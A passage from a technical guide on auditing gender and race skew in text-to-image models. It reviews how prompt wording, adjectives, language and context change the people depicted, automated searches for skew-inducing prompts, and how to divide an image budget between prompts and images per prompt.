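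One of Gupta and Brown's five templates was "a headshot of a {occupation}". The standard deviation of the share of men across the five templates averaged 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model. That spread reflects changes of setting as well as the headshot wording, and it includes noise from having only 20 images per prompt. Their existing images could still be used to compare "a headshot of" with "a photo of". Pooled over 20 occupations and four models, each template has 1,600 images, enough to detect an average difference of 3 or 4 points.

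### Adjectives and the hospital professions study

Even adjectives that describe personality can shift the gender of the people shown. *A Friendly Face* (2023) found that Midjourney showed more men for words such as "powerful" and "dominating" than for words such as "powerless", while DALL·E showed no significant gender difference between such groups of words. Stable Diffusion tended to show women for "portrait of a person" but mostly men across the prompts with adjectives, so adding almost any trait seems to have changed the majority gender.

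The most detailed evidence comes from Vandewiele and colleagues, who combined each of five hospital professions with four portrait qualifiers ("neutral", "aesthetic", "corporate" and "beautiful") and also tested each profession without a qualifier. Every prompt began with the same request for ultra-realistic photography and ended with a phrase such as "a corporate portrait of a surgeon". The team ran six open models on local machines, so no hidden software could alter the prompts. They generated 100 images per prompt with each model, 15,000 in all, and labelled the person in each image as a man or a woman by eye. They replaced 68 images that showed both a man and a woman, or nobody.

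All 3,000 images of nurses showed women, regardless of the model or qualifier. The table gives the average share of men across the other four professions (cardiologist, hospital director, paramedic and surgeon), recalculated from the published counts.

| Model | No qualifier | "neutral" | "aesthetic" | "corporate" | "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
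| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 99% | 99% | 87% | 96% | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 94% | 91% | 88% | 96% | 53% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 93% | 86% | 89% | 81% | 64% |
| SDXL | 91% | 86% | 91% | 84% | 66% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 33% | 27% | 20% | 60% | 13% |

The word "beautiful" shifted every model's images towards women, by 8 to 41 points. The paper also concludes that "corporate" reinforces male depictions, but the counts clearly support this only for FLUX, where the share of men rose by about 27 points. The share fell by about 12 points in HiDream and 7 in SDXL, and changed by no more than 3 in the other models.

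Individual professions shifted more than these averages. Men appeared in 17% of FLUX's surgeon portraits without a qualifier, 5% with "beautiful" and 67% with "corporate". The share of men among SDXL's paramedics fell from 82% to 20% with "beautiful". For HiDream's hospital directors, every qualifier lowered the share of men, from 72% to 57% for "aesthetic", 46% for "neutral", 25% for "corporate" and 15% for "beautiful". The 26-point drop for "neutral" is about four times the standard error. The largest swing in the paper, from 21% to 94% men for Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics, is uncertain because the counts for "corporate" add up to 110 images instead of 100. If the correct count is 84 men, the swing is 63 points.

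The share of men barely changed for Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage. Apart from nurses, Qwen-Image showed at least 99% men in every combination except "beautiful" paramedics, at 67%. HunyuanImage's surgeons and paramedics stayed at 99% or 100%, though its cardiologists and directors each varied by about 25 points. But the shares may have been stable only because they were too close to 100% to move much. The drop for Qwen-Image's paramedics suggests that adjectives do affect that model.

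### Clothing, settings and actions

An object added to a prompt can bring its own gender association. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, give the example of "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In the text encoder they examined, "pink" was closely related to images of women and "hat" to images of men. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on occupations with and without added details, using a score that is 0 when the genders are balanced and rises with the imbalance.

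The details made some occupations more balanced and others less so, although the average score was 0.69 in both conditions. The score fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics, but rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants and from 0.59 to 0.68 for secretaries.

Settings seem to matter less. In Kolli and colleagues' test of named jobs, new settings mainly changed the scene and camera framing. Prompts can also differ in length. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) uses prompts that range from a bare occupation to an expanded description.

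### Language and grammatical gender

Changing only the language of a prompt is hard, because some languages require a choice between masculine and feminine words where English does not. In German, a doctor is a "Doktor" or a "Doktorin". By convention, the masculine form also covers people whose gender is unknown, a usage that linguists call the generic masculine. A translator who writes "Doktor" follows this convention, but the word can also mean a male doctor.

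Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built a benchmark called MAGBIG to study this. It has 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives, and the team made 100 images per prompt with each of five models. The occupations appear in up to four forms:

- **Direct:** the prompt names the job, as in "a photo of an accountant". In Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, this becomes a generic masculine.
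- **Indirect:** the prompt describes the work, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession".
- **Feminine:** the prompt uses the feminine noun, in the five languages that have one.
- **Gender star:** the German prompt joins the masculine and feminine nouns into one word, with a star before the feminine ending.

The team measured skew as the average distance from 50%. Skew was substantial in every language, but its size had no clear link to grammatical gender. One model, MultiFusion, was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages have gendered nouns. Indirect prompts reduced skew on average but did not remove it, and for MultiFusion the reduction was not statistically significant in English or Spanish. Prompts with feminine nouns produced almost only women, so the models could show women in these jobs.

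The German gender star gave slightly less skew than the direct or indirect form. In the examples, it could change the person shown from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. This is probably because the model's tokenizer splits the word into pieces that include the feminine ending, which makes the star form resemble the feminine noun.

Describing a job also changes the composition of the image. The direct prompts tended to produce close portraits, while the indirect ones often showed people at work against a prominent background. Comparing a generic masculine with an indirect form therefore mixes the effects of grammar and setting. For languages outside a model's training, the skew was low and close to a random result. However, many of those images did not match the prompt, so a balanced result can mean that the model failed to process the prompt correctly.

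*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as "une sentinelle", a feminine French word for a guard. Across three commercial generators and five languages, masculine nouns produced men 73% of the time, compared with 22% for their English equivalents. Feminine nouns produced women 38% of the time. The abstract gives 28% for the English equivalents, but the paper's detailed results average about 35%, which fits the 3-point gain reported in the main text. In German, DALL·E 3 showed 28 percentage points fewer women for feminine nouns than for their English equivalents.

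The masculine effect is large, but other wording changed along with the noun. The English template has "a single human representing" before the noun. The French template starts with the noun, ends with "represented by a human", and uses masculine or feminine forms of the words for "single" and "engaged" to match the noun. The 51-point difference includes the effects of all these changes.

### Paraphrases and changes of context

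Variants are hard to compare mainly because many of them change the request as well as its wording. "A photo of a paramedic" and "a photograph of a paramedic" mean the same thing, but adding "at work" rules out a paramedic relaxing at home, and adding "corporate" suggests formal clothes, an office and perhaps a senior post.

A generator is inconsistent if exact paraphrases of a prompt give different group shares. If the shares differ between prompts that describe different contexts, the generator may be responding to a real difference in what the user wants, possibly in a stereotyped way. The right reference value may also change with the context, because the managers of an ambulance service may have a different gender mix from its crews.

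Research on language models had already shown that small edits to wording can change the result of a bias test. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, edited sentence templates from earlier bias tests. In a test of whether a model rated sentences about men or women as more positive, 13 of 40 edited templates gave a different verdict from the original. Nine turned a significant difference in favour of men into no significant difference, three did the opposite, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

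Another of their tests measured the share of positive traits that a model associated more strongly with men. It was 22% for sentences of the form "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% with "can be described as". These were text models, so the effects may differ in size for image generators. The edits also included changes of tense and added phrases, and the team did not require the reworded sentences to be exactly equivalent.

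Gupta and Brown's five templates have the same ambiguity. "A photo of a nurse" and "a person working as a nurse" are close in meaning, but two of the other templates add a workplace and the last asks for a headshot, so their spread of 9.6 to 13.3 points cannot show how inconsistent the models are when the request stays the same. Before generating any images, an auditor should mark each variant as a paraphrase or a change of context, and then analyse the two groups separately.

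### Four ways to produce variants

| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates crossed in a grid | Each chosen part, alone and in combination | Wordings the auditor did not think of |
| Word replacement by a masked language model | Which word in a prompt contributes most to the skew | Meaning, which the replacement can change |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Many sentence structures at low cost | Details that the model adds or drops |
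| Matched triplets | Whether the generator can show each alternative | Different neutral wordings of one request |

A grid combines every option for one part with every option for another, as in the hospital study. This can show that "corporate" raises the share of men among FLUX's surgeons but lowers it among HiDream's directors. But the number of prompts grows quickly. Five options for each of four parts would need 625 prompts per occupation. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays hand-written concepts as a branching tree, which helps users keep track of what they have tried.

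*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (Lin, Monteiro Paes et al., 2023) uses a masked language model, which fills in missing words, to find which words in a prompt cause skew. For the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital", 16% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed women. The researchers removed each word in turn, had the language model suggest replacements, and generated one image from each new prompt. Replacing "doctor" raised the share of women to 53%, and replacing "hospital" lowered it to 0%. A word's influence score is the change in the share when that word is replaced.

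Replacing one word at a time identifies "doctor" as the main source of the skew, but the replacements included "nurse" and "administrator", so the new prompts are not paraphrases of the original. The published shares are consistent with about 15 images per replaced word, which is too few for small scores to be reliable. The method can also fail when the skew is extreme. The prompt "The CEO of a Fortune 500 company" produced only images of men, and replacing any single word made no difference. Some words received a score only when the team replaced two at a time.

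A language model can paraphrase whole sentences, but it may add content. In a test of bias reduction rather than paraphrasing, *IMPLICIT-Bench* asked a model to make "A mover helping with relocation" less stereotypical while keeping the subject and scene. The model returned "a professional mover" in "work attire". Such additions would make a paraphrase less comparable with the original prompt. Friedrich and colleagues abandoned language-model translations because their format varied between languages, and switched to machine translation with a fixed sentence opening. Kolli and colleagues limited the risk of added content by using a language model only to suggest places and activities for their templates, then filtering the suggestions by hand.

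A matched triplet has one neutral prompt and two that state opposite attributes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, for example, "a person" sprinting on a track becomes "a Black person" and "a White person" in the same scene. The two explicit prompts show whether the generator can depict the alternative to the stereotype. When all three images from a triplet's neutral prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image produced the stereotypical attribute in 97% of images whose prompt specified it, but the opposite attribute in only 54% of images whose prompt specified that.

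Each scene has only one neutral wording, so the triplets cannot measure the effect of paraphrasing. The benchmark's overall rates cover only the 1,831 of 4,705 triplets that the researchers kept because their neutral images leaned towards the stereotype on Qwen-Image. The finding that 52% of neutral images showed the stereotype therefore does not apply to ordinary prompts. With new seeds, 61% of a sample of the kept triplets still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9% of the rejected ones.

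### Checking the variants

Every variant needs four checks. The first is that it neither states nor implies the attribute under audit. Searching for words such as "woman" and "his" finds the obvious cases. For the rest, the auditor can ask whether the prompt would still make sense if the person belonged to another group. "A pregnant doctor" fails this test for gender. "A doctor in a pink hat" passes, but the hat changes the context. Neutrality also depends on the attribute, since "a woman in a wedding dress" is neutral for race but not for gender.

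Language models can help find doubtful prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* showed four models one prompt at a time, and they labelled 74% to 89% of the neutral prompts as neutral. A person needs to check the remaining prompts, because a language model may read a stereotype into a sentence that doesn't state one.

The second check is whether human readers find the same meaning in the paraphrases. Seshadri and colleagues had a small group of language-processing experts vote on each edit. A stricter test would ask readers whether someone who requested a picture with one prompt would accept any picture that fits the other, and then repeat the question with the prompts swapped. Both questions are needed because one prompt may be narrower than the other. Any picture of a paramedic at work fits "a paramedic", but a picture of a paramedic could also show one off duty. Translations need review by native speakers,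 who corrected about 10% of the machine translations in MAGBIG, including one that rendered "groundskeeper" as "Hausmeister", which is closer to "janitor".

The third check is that a person is visible, which requires a small pilot batch from each prompt. MultiFusion typically needed 109 attempts to produce 100 visible faces from a direct prompt and 122 from an indirect one, so about 8% and 18% of the images had no visible face. If the auditor discards those images, the remaining ones may no longer be comparable. The auditor should also use the pilot to check that the person appears to have the right job.

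Finally, the wording should be natural. Girrbach and colleagues used a language model to correct phrases such as "a person is sleep", but one of the finished prompts they give as an example is "a person inside the piano story". Results from an odd phrase may reflect how a generator handles unfamiliar text instead of how it responds to ordinary users. The auditor should settle the list before seeing any group shares, so that the results cannot influence which wordings stay.

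### A worked grid for paramedics

Paramedics are a good example because several models in the hospital study showed a mix of men and women, so the percentage of men could rise or fall. In the grid below, the rows are paraphrases and the columns are contexts. Each cell is one prompt with 200 images, for a total of 2,400 images. The percentages of men are invented.

| Wording | No added context | "beside an ambulance" | "corporate" | Average |
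|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a paramedic" | 70% | 79% | 58% | 69% |
| "a photograph of a paramedic" | 67% | 76% | 55% | 66% |
| "a photo showing a paramedic" | 71% | 80% | 59% | 70% |
| "a photo of a person working as a paramedic" | 56% | 69% | 40% | 55% |
| Average | 66% | 76% | 53% | 65% |

The ambulance phrase goes at the end of the prompt, and "corporate" goes before "photo" or "photograph". The variants don't use "at work", a more obvious context, because "a person working as a paramedic at work" is too clumsy to pass the last check.

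The auditor first compares the paraphrases within each column. The top three differ by at most 4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 5 points for a difference between two cells. The fourth is lower in every column, and its average is 11 to 15 points below the others, with a standard error of about 3. If readers judged all four requests to be equivalent, this gap is evidence that the generator is inconsistent.

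The column averages show the effect of context. Adding the ambulance raises the share of men by 10 points, and adding "corporate" lowers it by 13, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The auditor should report these results as responses to different requests.

The standard deviation of all twelve percentages is 11.7 points. To measure how much the percentages vary among paraphrases of the same request, the auditor calculates the variance of the four percentages in each column, averages the three variances and takes the square root, which gives 7.1 points. Both figures include sampling noise.

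## Searching for the wordings that produce the most skew

The paramedic grid tests only the wordings its author thought of. An auditor looking for the worst natural wording, one of the four audit targets, also needs prompts nobody would think to list. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents Bias-Guided Prompt Search, a program that searches for them. It builds each prompt one word or part of a word at a time, keeping the drafts that read naturally and push the generator towards a chosen group.

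### How the search works

For a search aimed at men, the steps are:

1. Mistral 7B, an open language model, receives an instruction to write one sentence asking for a photo of a person, without mentioning gender or using gendered pronouns. The sentence has to begin "A photo of a person working as a".
2. The language model proposes continuations. The search holds ten drafts at a time and extends them into 100 candidates.
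3. For each candidate, the image generator runs a single denoising step on ten half-finished pictures that started from different noise. A small classifier reads the generator's activations, the numbers passing through the middle of its network, and estimates how likely each picture is to show a man.
4. The search scores every candidate, keeps the best ten, and returns to step 2 until the sentences end or reach 20 tokens (words or parts of words). This procedure is known as beam search.

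The score for a prompt s is

J(s) = log P(s) + λ log[(1/K) Σ P(A = a | noise i, s)],

where P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to the text, A is the attribute, a is the group the search is aiming for, and K is the number of noise samples, here ten. The average in square brackets is a cheap estimate of p(s), the group share that an auditor would otherwise measure from finished images.

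The number λ sets how much naturalness the search trades for more skew. If one draft has a 77% chance of producing an image of a man and another has a 70% chance, the first scores higher at λ = 10 if its text is at most 2.6 times less likely than the other's. At λ = 100, it scores higher even if its text is almost 14,000 times less likely.

The team also tried PEZ, which uses no language model and instead adjusts the prompt's tokens directly so that the classifier gives the desired result. It returned gibberish such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", and 94% of its prompts meant to produce men in Stable Diffusion 1.5 revealed the intended gender.

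### Results on one model and two debiased versions

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had adjusted to reduce bias. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) trained the model towards a target mix of groups and greatly reduced gender and racial bias on occupation prompts. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) introduced the other method, DiffLens, which finds the internal features most closely tied to a bias and adjusts them during generation.

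Each automated method produced 100 prompts. The team discarded those that revealed the gender and made ten images from each of the rest. They labelled the images with a different classifier from the one that had guided the search, so a prompt could not score well merely because the first classifier mislabelled its images. The table gives the share of men, with 95% margins of error of 1 to 6 percentage points.

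| Source of the prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fine-tuned version | DiffLens version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, unguided | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model, told to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search, λ = 10 | 76% | 64% | 45% |
| Search, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The 53% in the first row is another average that hides skew. As Plitsis and colleagues explain, the human-written list mixes jobs stereotyped as male with jobs stereotyped as female.

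Searches aimed at women were less successful. At λ = 100, the share of women was 66% on the original model, up from 27% with unguided prompts. On the fine-tuned model, the share was 42%, below the 51% from the human-written prompts.

Part of the rise from 69% to 91% men comes from the choice of job and not from the wording around it, because the search was free to name any occupation. Its male-directed prompts include a mechanic and a jazz musician, while the female-directed ones include a makeup artist and several librarians. A second experiment fixed the job in advance and let the search write only the rest of the sentence:

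| Occupation | Men, unguided | Men, search for men | Women, unguided | Women, search for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 62% | 77% | 34% | 70% |
| Doctor | 67% | 82% | 33% | 78% |
| Engineer | 73% | 84% | 21% | 68% |
| Librarian | 53% | 75% | 39% | 75% |
| Nurse | 40% | 61% | 52% | 87% |
| Scientist | 69% | 83% | 29% | 64% |

With the job held constant, the search raised the share of men by 11 to 22 percentage points or the share of women by 35 to 47. Images of doctors could show 82% men or 78% women, depending on the rest of the prompt.

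Short phrases account for some of the largest shifts. According to Plitsis and colleagues, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. For artists, "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women, consistent with the effect of "beautiful" on the hospital portraits. Words about technology, music and thought tended to accompany men, and words about crafts, books and gardens tended to accompany women. An audit that tested only job titles would have missed the association between concentration and men. Auditors can now add phrases about concentration to a grid and measure their effect properly.

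### Balanced on the prompts used to balance it

The fine-tuned version looks balanced on the human-written prompts, with 49% men. Those prompts come from the same project that did the fine-tuning, and all have the form "A photo of the face of a [occupation], a person". When the prompts were instead ordinary sentences about people at work, written by a language model with no search and no instruction to be biased, the share of men rose to 59%.

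The result for race is clearer. The classifier sorted faces into four groups, so an even split would be 25% each, and its "White" group also included Middle Eastern and Latino faces. The fine-tuned version gave 28% White and 23% Black faces on the human-written prompts, but 48% and 13% on the unguided language-model prompts, which were new everyday sentences. The search was not needed to expose this skew and did not increase it, since the white-directed prompts at λ = 100 gave only 40% White faces.

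A model can therefore look balanced on the prompts used to balance it but be skewed on others. Shen and colleagues say that their method can cover more concepts if the developer adds prompts for them to the training data, but this requires the developer to think of those concepts. Li and colleagues found related failures when they added clothing and colours to occupation prompts. With the debiasing method SelfDisc, these additions raised the imbalance score (0 is balanced) from 0.09 to 0.42 for mechanics and from 0.38 to 0.76 for secretaries. The average over a wider set of occupations hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, so added detail does not always undo the correction.

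The DiffLens version overcorrected, producing 31% men on the human-written prompts. The strongest search raised that share to 67%, moving it from 19 points below parity to 17 points above. A user of this version could get mostly women or mostly men from prompts that don't specify gender.

Developers can use the discovered prompts for further training. Plitsis and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model 2,000 more training steps, once with searched prompts and once with standard occupation prompts. In the test at λ = 100, the model trained on searched prompts produced 47% men, and the model trained on occupation prompts produced 71%. The next audit then needs prompts from another source, because the searched prompts were used to balance the model.

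### A plain instruction is often as good

Adding one sentence to the language model's instructions often worked about as well as the search. The sentence asked it to bias the picture subtly towards men while still appearing gender-neutral, and the resulting prompts (third row of the first table) produced more skew than the search at λ = 10 on both the original and fine-tuned models. At λ = 100 the search was ahead by 6 points on the original model, barely more than the margin of error, and by 3 points on the fine-tuned one, which is within it. The search was clearly better only on the DiffLens version and at finding prompts that favour women on the original model, where it produced 66% women and the instruction 46%.

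Among newer models, the search produced more skew than the instruction on SDXL but less on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, in both directions. On SDXL, the strongest search reached 95% men or 83% women, against 90% and 50% for the instruction. On Flux, the instruction gave 81% men or 68% women, while the search reached at most 68% and 53%, whatever its settings. To save computing time on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the team ran the search with one noise sample per candidate instead of ten, which may have weakened it.

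The pattern makes sense if a language model has already learned the common stereotypes, because it can then write a prompt about a mechanic without information from the image generator. Guidance from inside the generator matters more when the goal is to push against the model's usual tendency, or when a correction has already fixed the obvious cases. An auditor should try the instruction first, since it costs almost nothing and works on any service.

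The search takes much more computation than testing an ordinary prompt. Finding each prompt takes 20,000 passes through the denoising network, or about 2.4 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. The same computation could generate a few hundred images, enough to test 20 or more ordinary prompts with ten images each. The published baselines are averages over all the prompts. A fairer comparison would use the most skewed prompt from such a batch, retested with new images.

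### Problems with the prompts it finds

The search uses a classifier trained on the generator's internal activations, so it requires access to them. Developers have this access for their own systems, and anyone has it for an openly downloadable model, but an outside auditor of a commercial service usually does not.

At λ = 100, 17% of the male-directed prompts for the original model failed the neutrality check because they revealed the gender, as did 22% for the fine-tuned version and 10% for DiffLens. The team removed these prompts before calculating the shares in the table. Some of the examples that the paper presents as discoveries still signal gender or race. One describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another puts an engineer in a red dress. A third, for a photo of a person with an object, mentions an "Angela Davis-style beret", which names a Black woman.

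The discovered prompts are also less natural than the objective suggests. By perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, the male-directed prompts at λ = 10 were slightly more natural than the unguided ones. But GPT-5's plausibility ratings fell from 3.76 for unguided prompts to 2.82 at λ = 10 and 2.60 at λ = 100. Text can be easy for a language model to predict even if few users would type it. Most of the discovered prompts also change the context rather than paraphrase the same request (serving cake at a party and studying blueprints, for example, are different requests), so they provide little evidence about a generator's consistency.

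Ten images are too few to judge any single prompt. If a prompt's true share is 90% men, it will give ten men out of ten about 35% of the time, so a list of the most extreme prompts will include many that are there partly by luck. Prompts near balance are also hard to classify. The paper lists a prompt for a violinist in a sunlit studio, with 44% men and 56% women, as both female-biasing and balanced. Anyone who picks a prompt for its extreme result should generate a new, larger batch from it before quoting a figure.

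### Searching from the images alone

A search can also work without access to the model's internals. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and alters them. A language model writes 15 prompts of up to eight words, and the image generator makes 15 pictures from each. The program keeps the five most biased prompts, gets two variations on each from the language model, and adds five new random prompts for the next round. A run of 25 rounds needs 5,625 images.

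To score a prompt, the program has the language model list 15 possible readings of it, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". It then uses CLIP to check whether each reading has a matching image and each image a matching reading. Many unmatched readings indicate that the generator keeps depicting the same few. The method did better than drawing 15 new random prompts in every round, with both approaches using the same number of images.

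The score covers any kind of repetition. The results included a dog that always played on grass and violets that always appeared in close-up. When the team restricted the readings to gender, race and age, the search found a prompt for which FLUX.1 Schnell drew only male scientists. The score does not measure each group's share of the images, so an auditor would still have to label the images from each discovered prompt.

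Each of the four models was most biased on the prompts found by searching on that model, but those prompts also produced fairly strong bias in the other three. An auditor could therefore search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on a commercial one. Using those prompts to rank the two models would be unfair, because they cover the open model's weak points but only some of the commercial model's. For a fair comparison, the auditor would run a separate search on each model with the same budget.

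### Searching for attributes instead of prompts

The searches for gender and race assume the auditor already knows which attribute to test. Two earlier tools use a language model to suggest attributes.

*OpenBias* (2024) starts from a collection of captions. A language model proposes biases that images made from these captions might show, each with a question and a set of possible answers. The generator then makes the images, a visual question-answering model answers the questions about them, and the program counts the answers.

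*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) starts from a single prompt. A language model lists the ways in which images made from that prompt could be biased and writes alternative prompts for each, such as "a Native American philosopher" for "a philosopher". The generator makes 48 images from each prompt, including the original. If the original images resemble one alternative much more than the others, the tool reports a strong bias of that kind. For "a philosopher" on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the strongest biases were in culture, gender and facial expression, and most of the philosophers looked Greek.

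| Method | What the auditor supplies | What the program looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | An attribute and a group | Prompts that favour the group |
| MineTheGap | Nothing, or a type of bias | Prompts with repetitive images |
| OpenBias | A set of captions | Attributes that are skewed across them |
| TIBET | One prompt | Attributes that are skewed for it |

The language model's suggestions of possible biases are usually sensible but incomplete. Chinchure and colleagues asked people to judge possible biases for 100 prompts. People agreed with 90% of the model's suggestions, but the suggestions covered only 54% of the biases that people considered relevant, or 87% for social attributes such as gender and age. A suggested attribute can also turn out to be useless once the images are generated. Cohen and colleagues report that OpenBias proposed the person's gender, age and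 activity for a caption about a person holding a hot dog, although the images showed no person.

These tools widen an audit, but unlike prompt search, neither tests whether another wording of the same caption would give a different result. Replacing one word at a time, as in the influence scores for "a respected doctor at the hospital", partly does this, but it covers only wordings close to the original sentence. An auditor could use TIBET to choose the attributes for a prompt and then search for the wordings that skew each attribute most.

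### Worst case and prevalence

A search for the most skewed wordings can show whether an ordinary-looking request can give an extreme result, but estimating how often requests give skewed results takes a representative sample. Suppose that 65% of the scientists in generated images are men across typical requests, that adding "with intense focus" raises this to 95%, and that one request in 200 contains the phrase. Those requests add only 0.15 points to the overall share of men, although the people who make them get almost no women.

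Pooling sampled prompts with prompts found by searching for skew gives a figure that measures neither the typical skew nor the most skew that wording can produce. If 100 sampled prompts average 60% men and an auditor adds 20 searched ones at 95%, the pooled figure is 66%, and it would keep rising as more searched prompts were added. The searched prompts belong in a separate list, with the direction of the search, the number of prompts tried and the number rejected for revealing the attribute. Searching in both directions is worth the extra work, since a range such as 82% men to 78% women for doctors is more informative than either end alone.

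The outcome also depends on who or what does the searching. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), seven language models each wrote 1,000 questions meant to provoke toxic answers about women, and four chatbots replied. Which chatbot looked fairest depended on which model had written the questions. For the same reason, an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that adversarial testing in general often misses faults, especially when testers have limited access or resources.

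Even a large designed set of prompts can miss the wordings that produce the most skew. Kolli and colleagues wrote 18 prompts for each of their 92 jobs and found that many associations barely changed with the setting. But they had filtered out suggested places and activities that were rare, implausible or likely to induce stereotypes. That filter suits a study of ordinary contexts, and it excludes much of the range in which Plitsis and colleagues found their largest shifts, so the two results are compatible. Plitsis and colleagues also ran most of their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Kolli and colleagues did not include.

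An auditor needs a log of real requests to learn how common a discovered problem is. The log will rarely contain the exact prompt, so it is better to search for the pattern behind it, such as any request for a person at work that mentions concentration or a serious expression. The weight is the share of logged requests that match, and the group share is measured in new images generated from a random sample of those matches. If nothing matches, the prompt can stay on the list of worst cases, but the auditor has no grounds for saying that users encounter it.

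## How many prompts and how many images

When two wordings give different group shares, the gap may come partly from the wording and partly from sampling noise. An auditor can reduce the noise by making more images from each prompt, or can spread the same number of images over more prompts. If the goal is to estimate an average over many possible wordings, adding prompts usually helps far more than adding images per prompt.

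### Two sources of error

Suppose that an auditor picks K prompts at random from the target population, makes n images from each, and averages the K shares with equal weights. The variance of that average is

τ²/K + v/(Kn).

Here τ, the between-prompt spread, is the standard deviation of the true shares p(s), and v is the within-prompt variance, p(s)(1 − p(s)), averaged over the prompts. The standard error is the square root of the total. More images per prompt shrink only the second term, so the auditor needs more prompts to shrink the first.

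For example, take a budget of 1,000 images, an average share of 70% and a between-prompt spread of 10 points. The within-prompt variance is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.1², or 0.20.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Error from wording | Error from noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 points | 1.4 points | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

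With a single prompt, nearly all the error comes from the choice of wording, and even a million images would leave the standard error at 10 points.

The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage does not account for images that share a prompt. It gives 1.4 points for every row, which is right only when each image comes from a different prompt. An auditor who applied it to five prompts would report a 95% margin of about 3 points either way, but the real margin is at least 9 points.

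Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety tests of language models. For image prompts it is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of images per prompt and ρ is the share of total variance due to differences between prompts. In the example, ρ is 0.01/0.21, or about 0.05. With five prompts the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 images give as precise an estimate of the average as 95 images from 95 separate prompts would. With one prompt, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 21 images, each from a separate prompt.

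One image per prompt gives the most precise average for a given number of images, but it is rarely the best plan, because each prompt takes work to write and check. If a new prompt takes as much work as c images, the best number of images per prompt is about √(c × v/τ²). With the figures above, v/τ² is 20, so a prompt that takes as much work as five images calls for 10 images each, and one that takes as much as 50 calls for about 32. The auditor also needs at least two images per prompt to tell differences between prompts from random variation between images of the same prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that with one output per prompt, a difference between prompts could just as easily come from chance.

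### When images per prompt matter more

Published audits vary widely in how many images they make per prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* used 1,024 prompts with ten images each, while Balestri used four phrases with 400 images each. Using many prompts suits estimating an average over many requests, while making many images per phrase allows statements about particular phrases.

Three images per prompt are enough for an average over the 1,831 scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, but too few to tell much about any one scene. The benchmark uses stereotype ratings from 0 to 5 to measure each scene's "lean", which is how much closer its neutral image is to the stereotyped version than to the opposite one. With new images for 300 of the scenes kept in the benchmark, the average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20, because some scenes had qualified partly by luck.

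An auditor who wants the worst result over a list of wordings also needs many images for each wording. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives an interval for the largest gap between a group share and its reference value over K settings. Its 95% margin is √(ln(40K)/(2n)), where n is the number of images per setting. The paper applies the formula to guidance scales, but it also holds for a fixed list of wordings. With 1,000 images split evenly, the margin is 12 points for five wordings and 44 points for 50, which is too wide to be useful. The formula is conservative, so the real error will usually be smaller. Even so, the division of images that works best for estimating an average is a poor one for finding the worst case.

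### How much of a sensitivity index is noise

The most direct published measurement of sensitivity to wording comes from Gupta and Brown's test of 20 occupations on four versions of Stable Diffusion. In full, their five templates were:

- "a photo of a {occupation}"
- "a professional photograph of a {occupation} at work"
- "a realistic image of a {occupation} in a workplace setting"
- "a person working as a {occupation}"
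- "a headshot of a {occupation}"

Each prompt produced 20 images, which gave every occupation 100 images per version. On average, the share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points below the US workforce figure, depending on the version, although some of the workforce figures, such as the one for "cleaner", are debatable.

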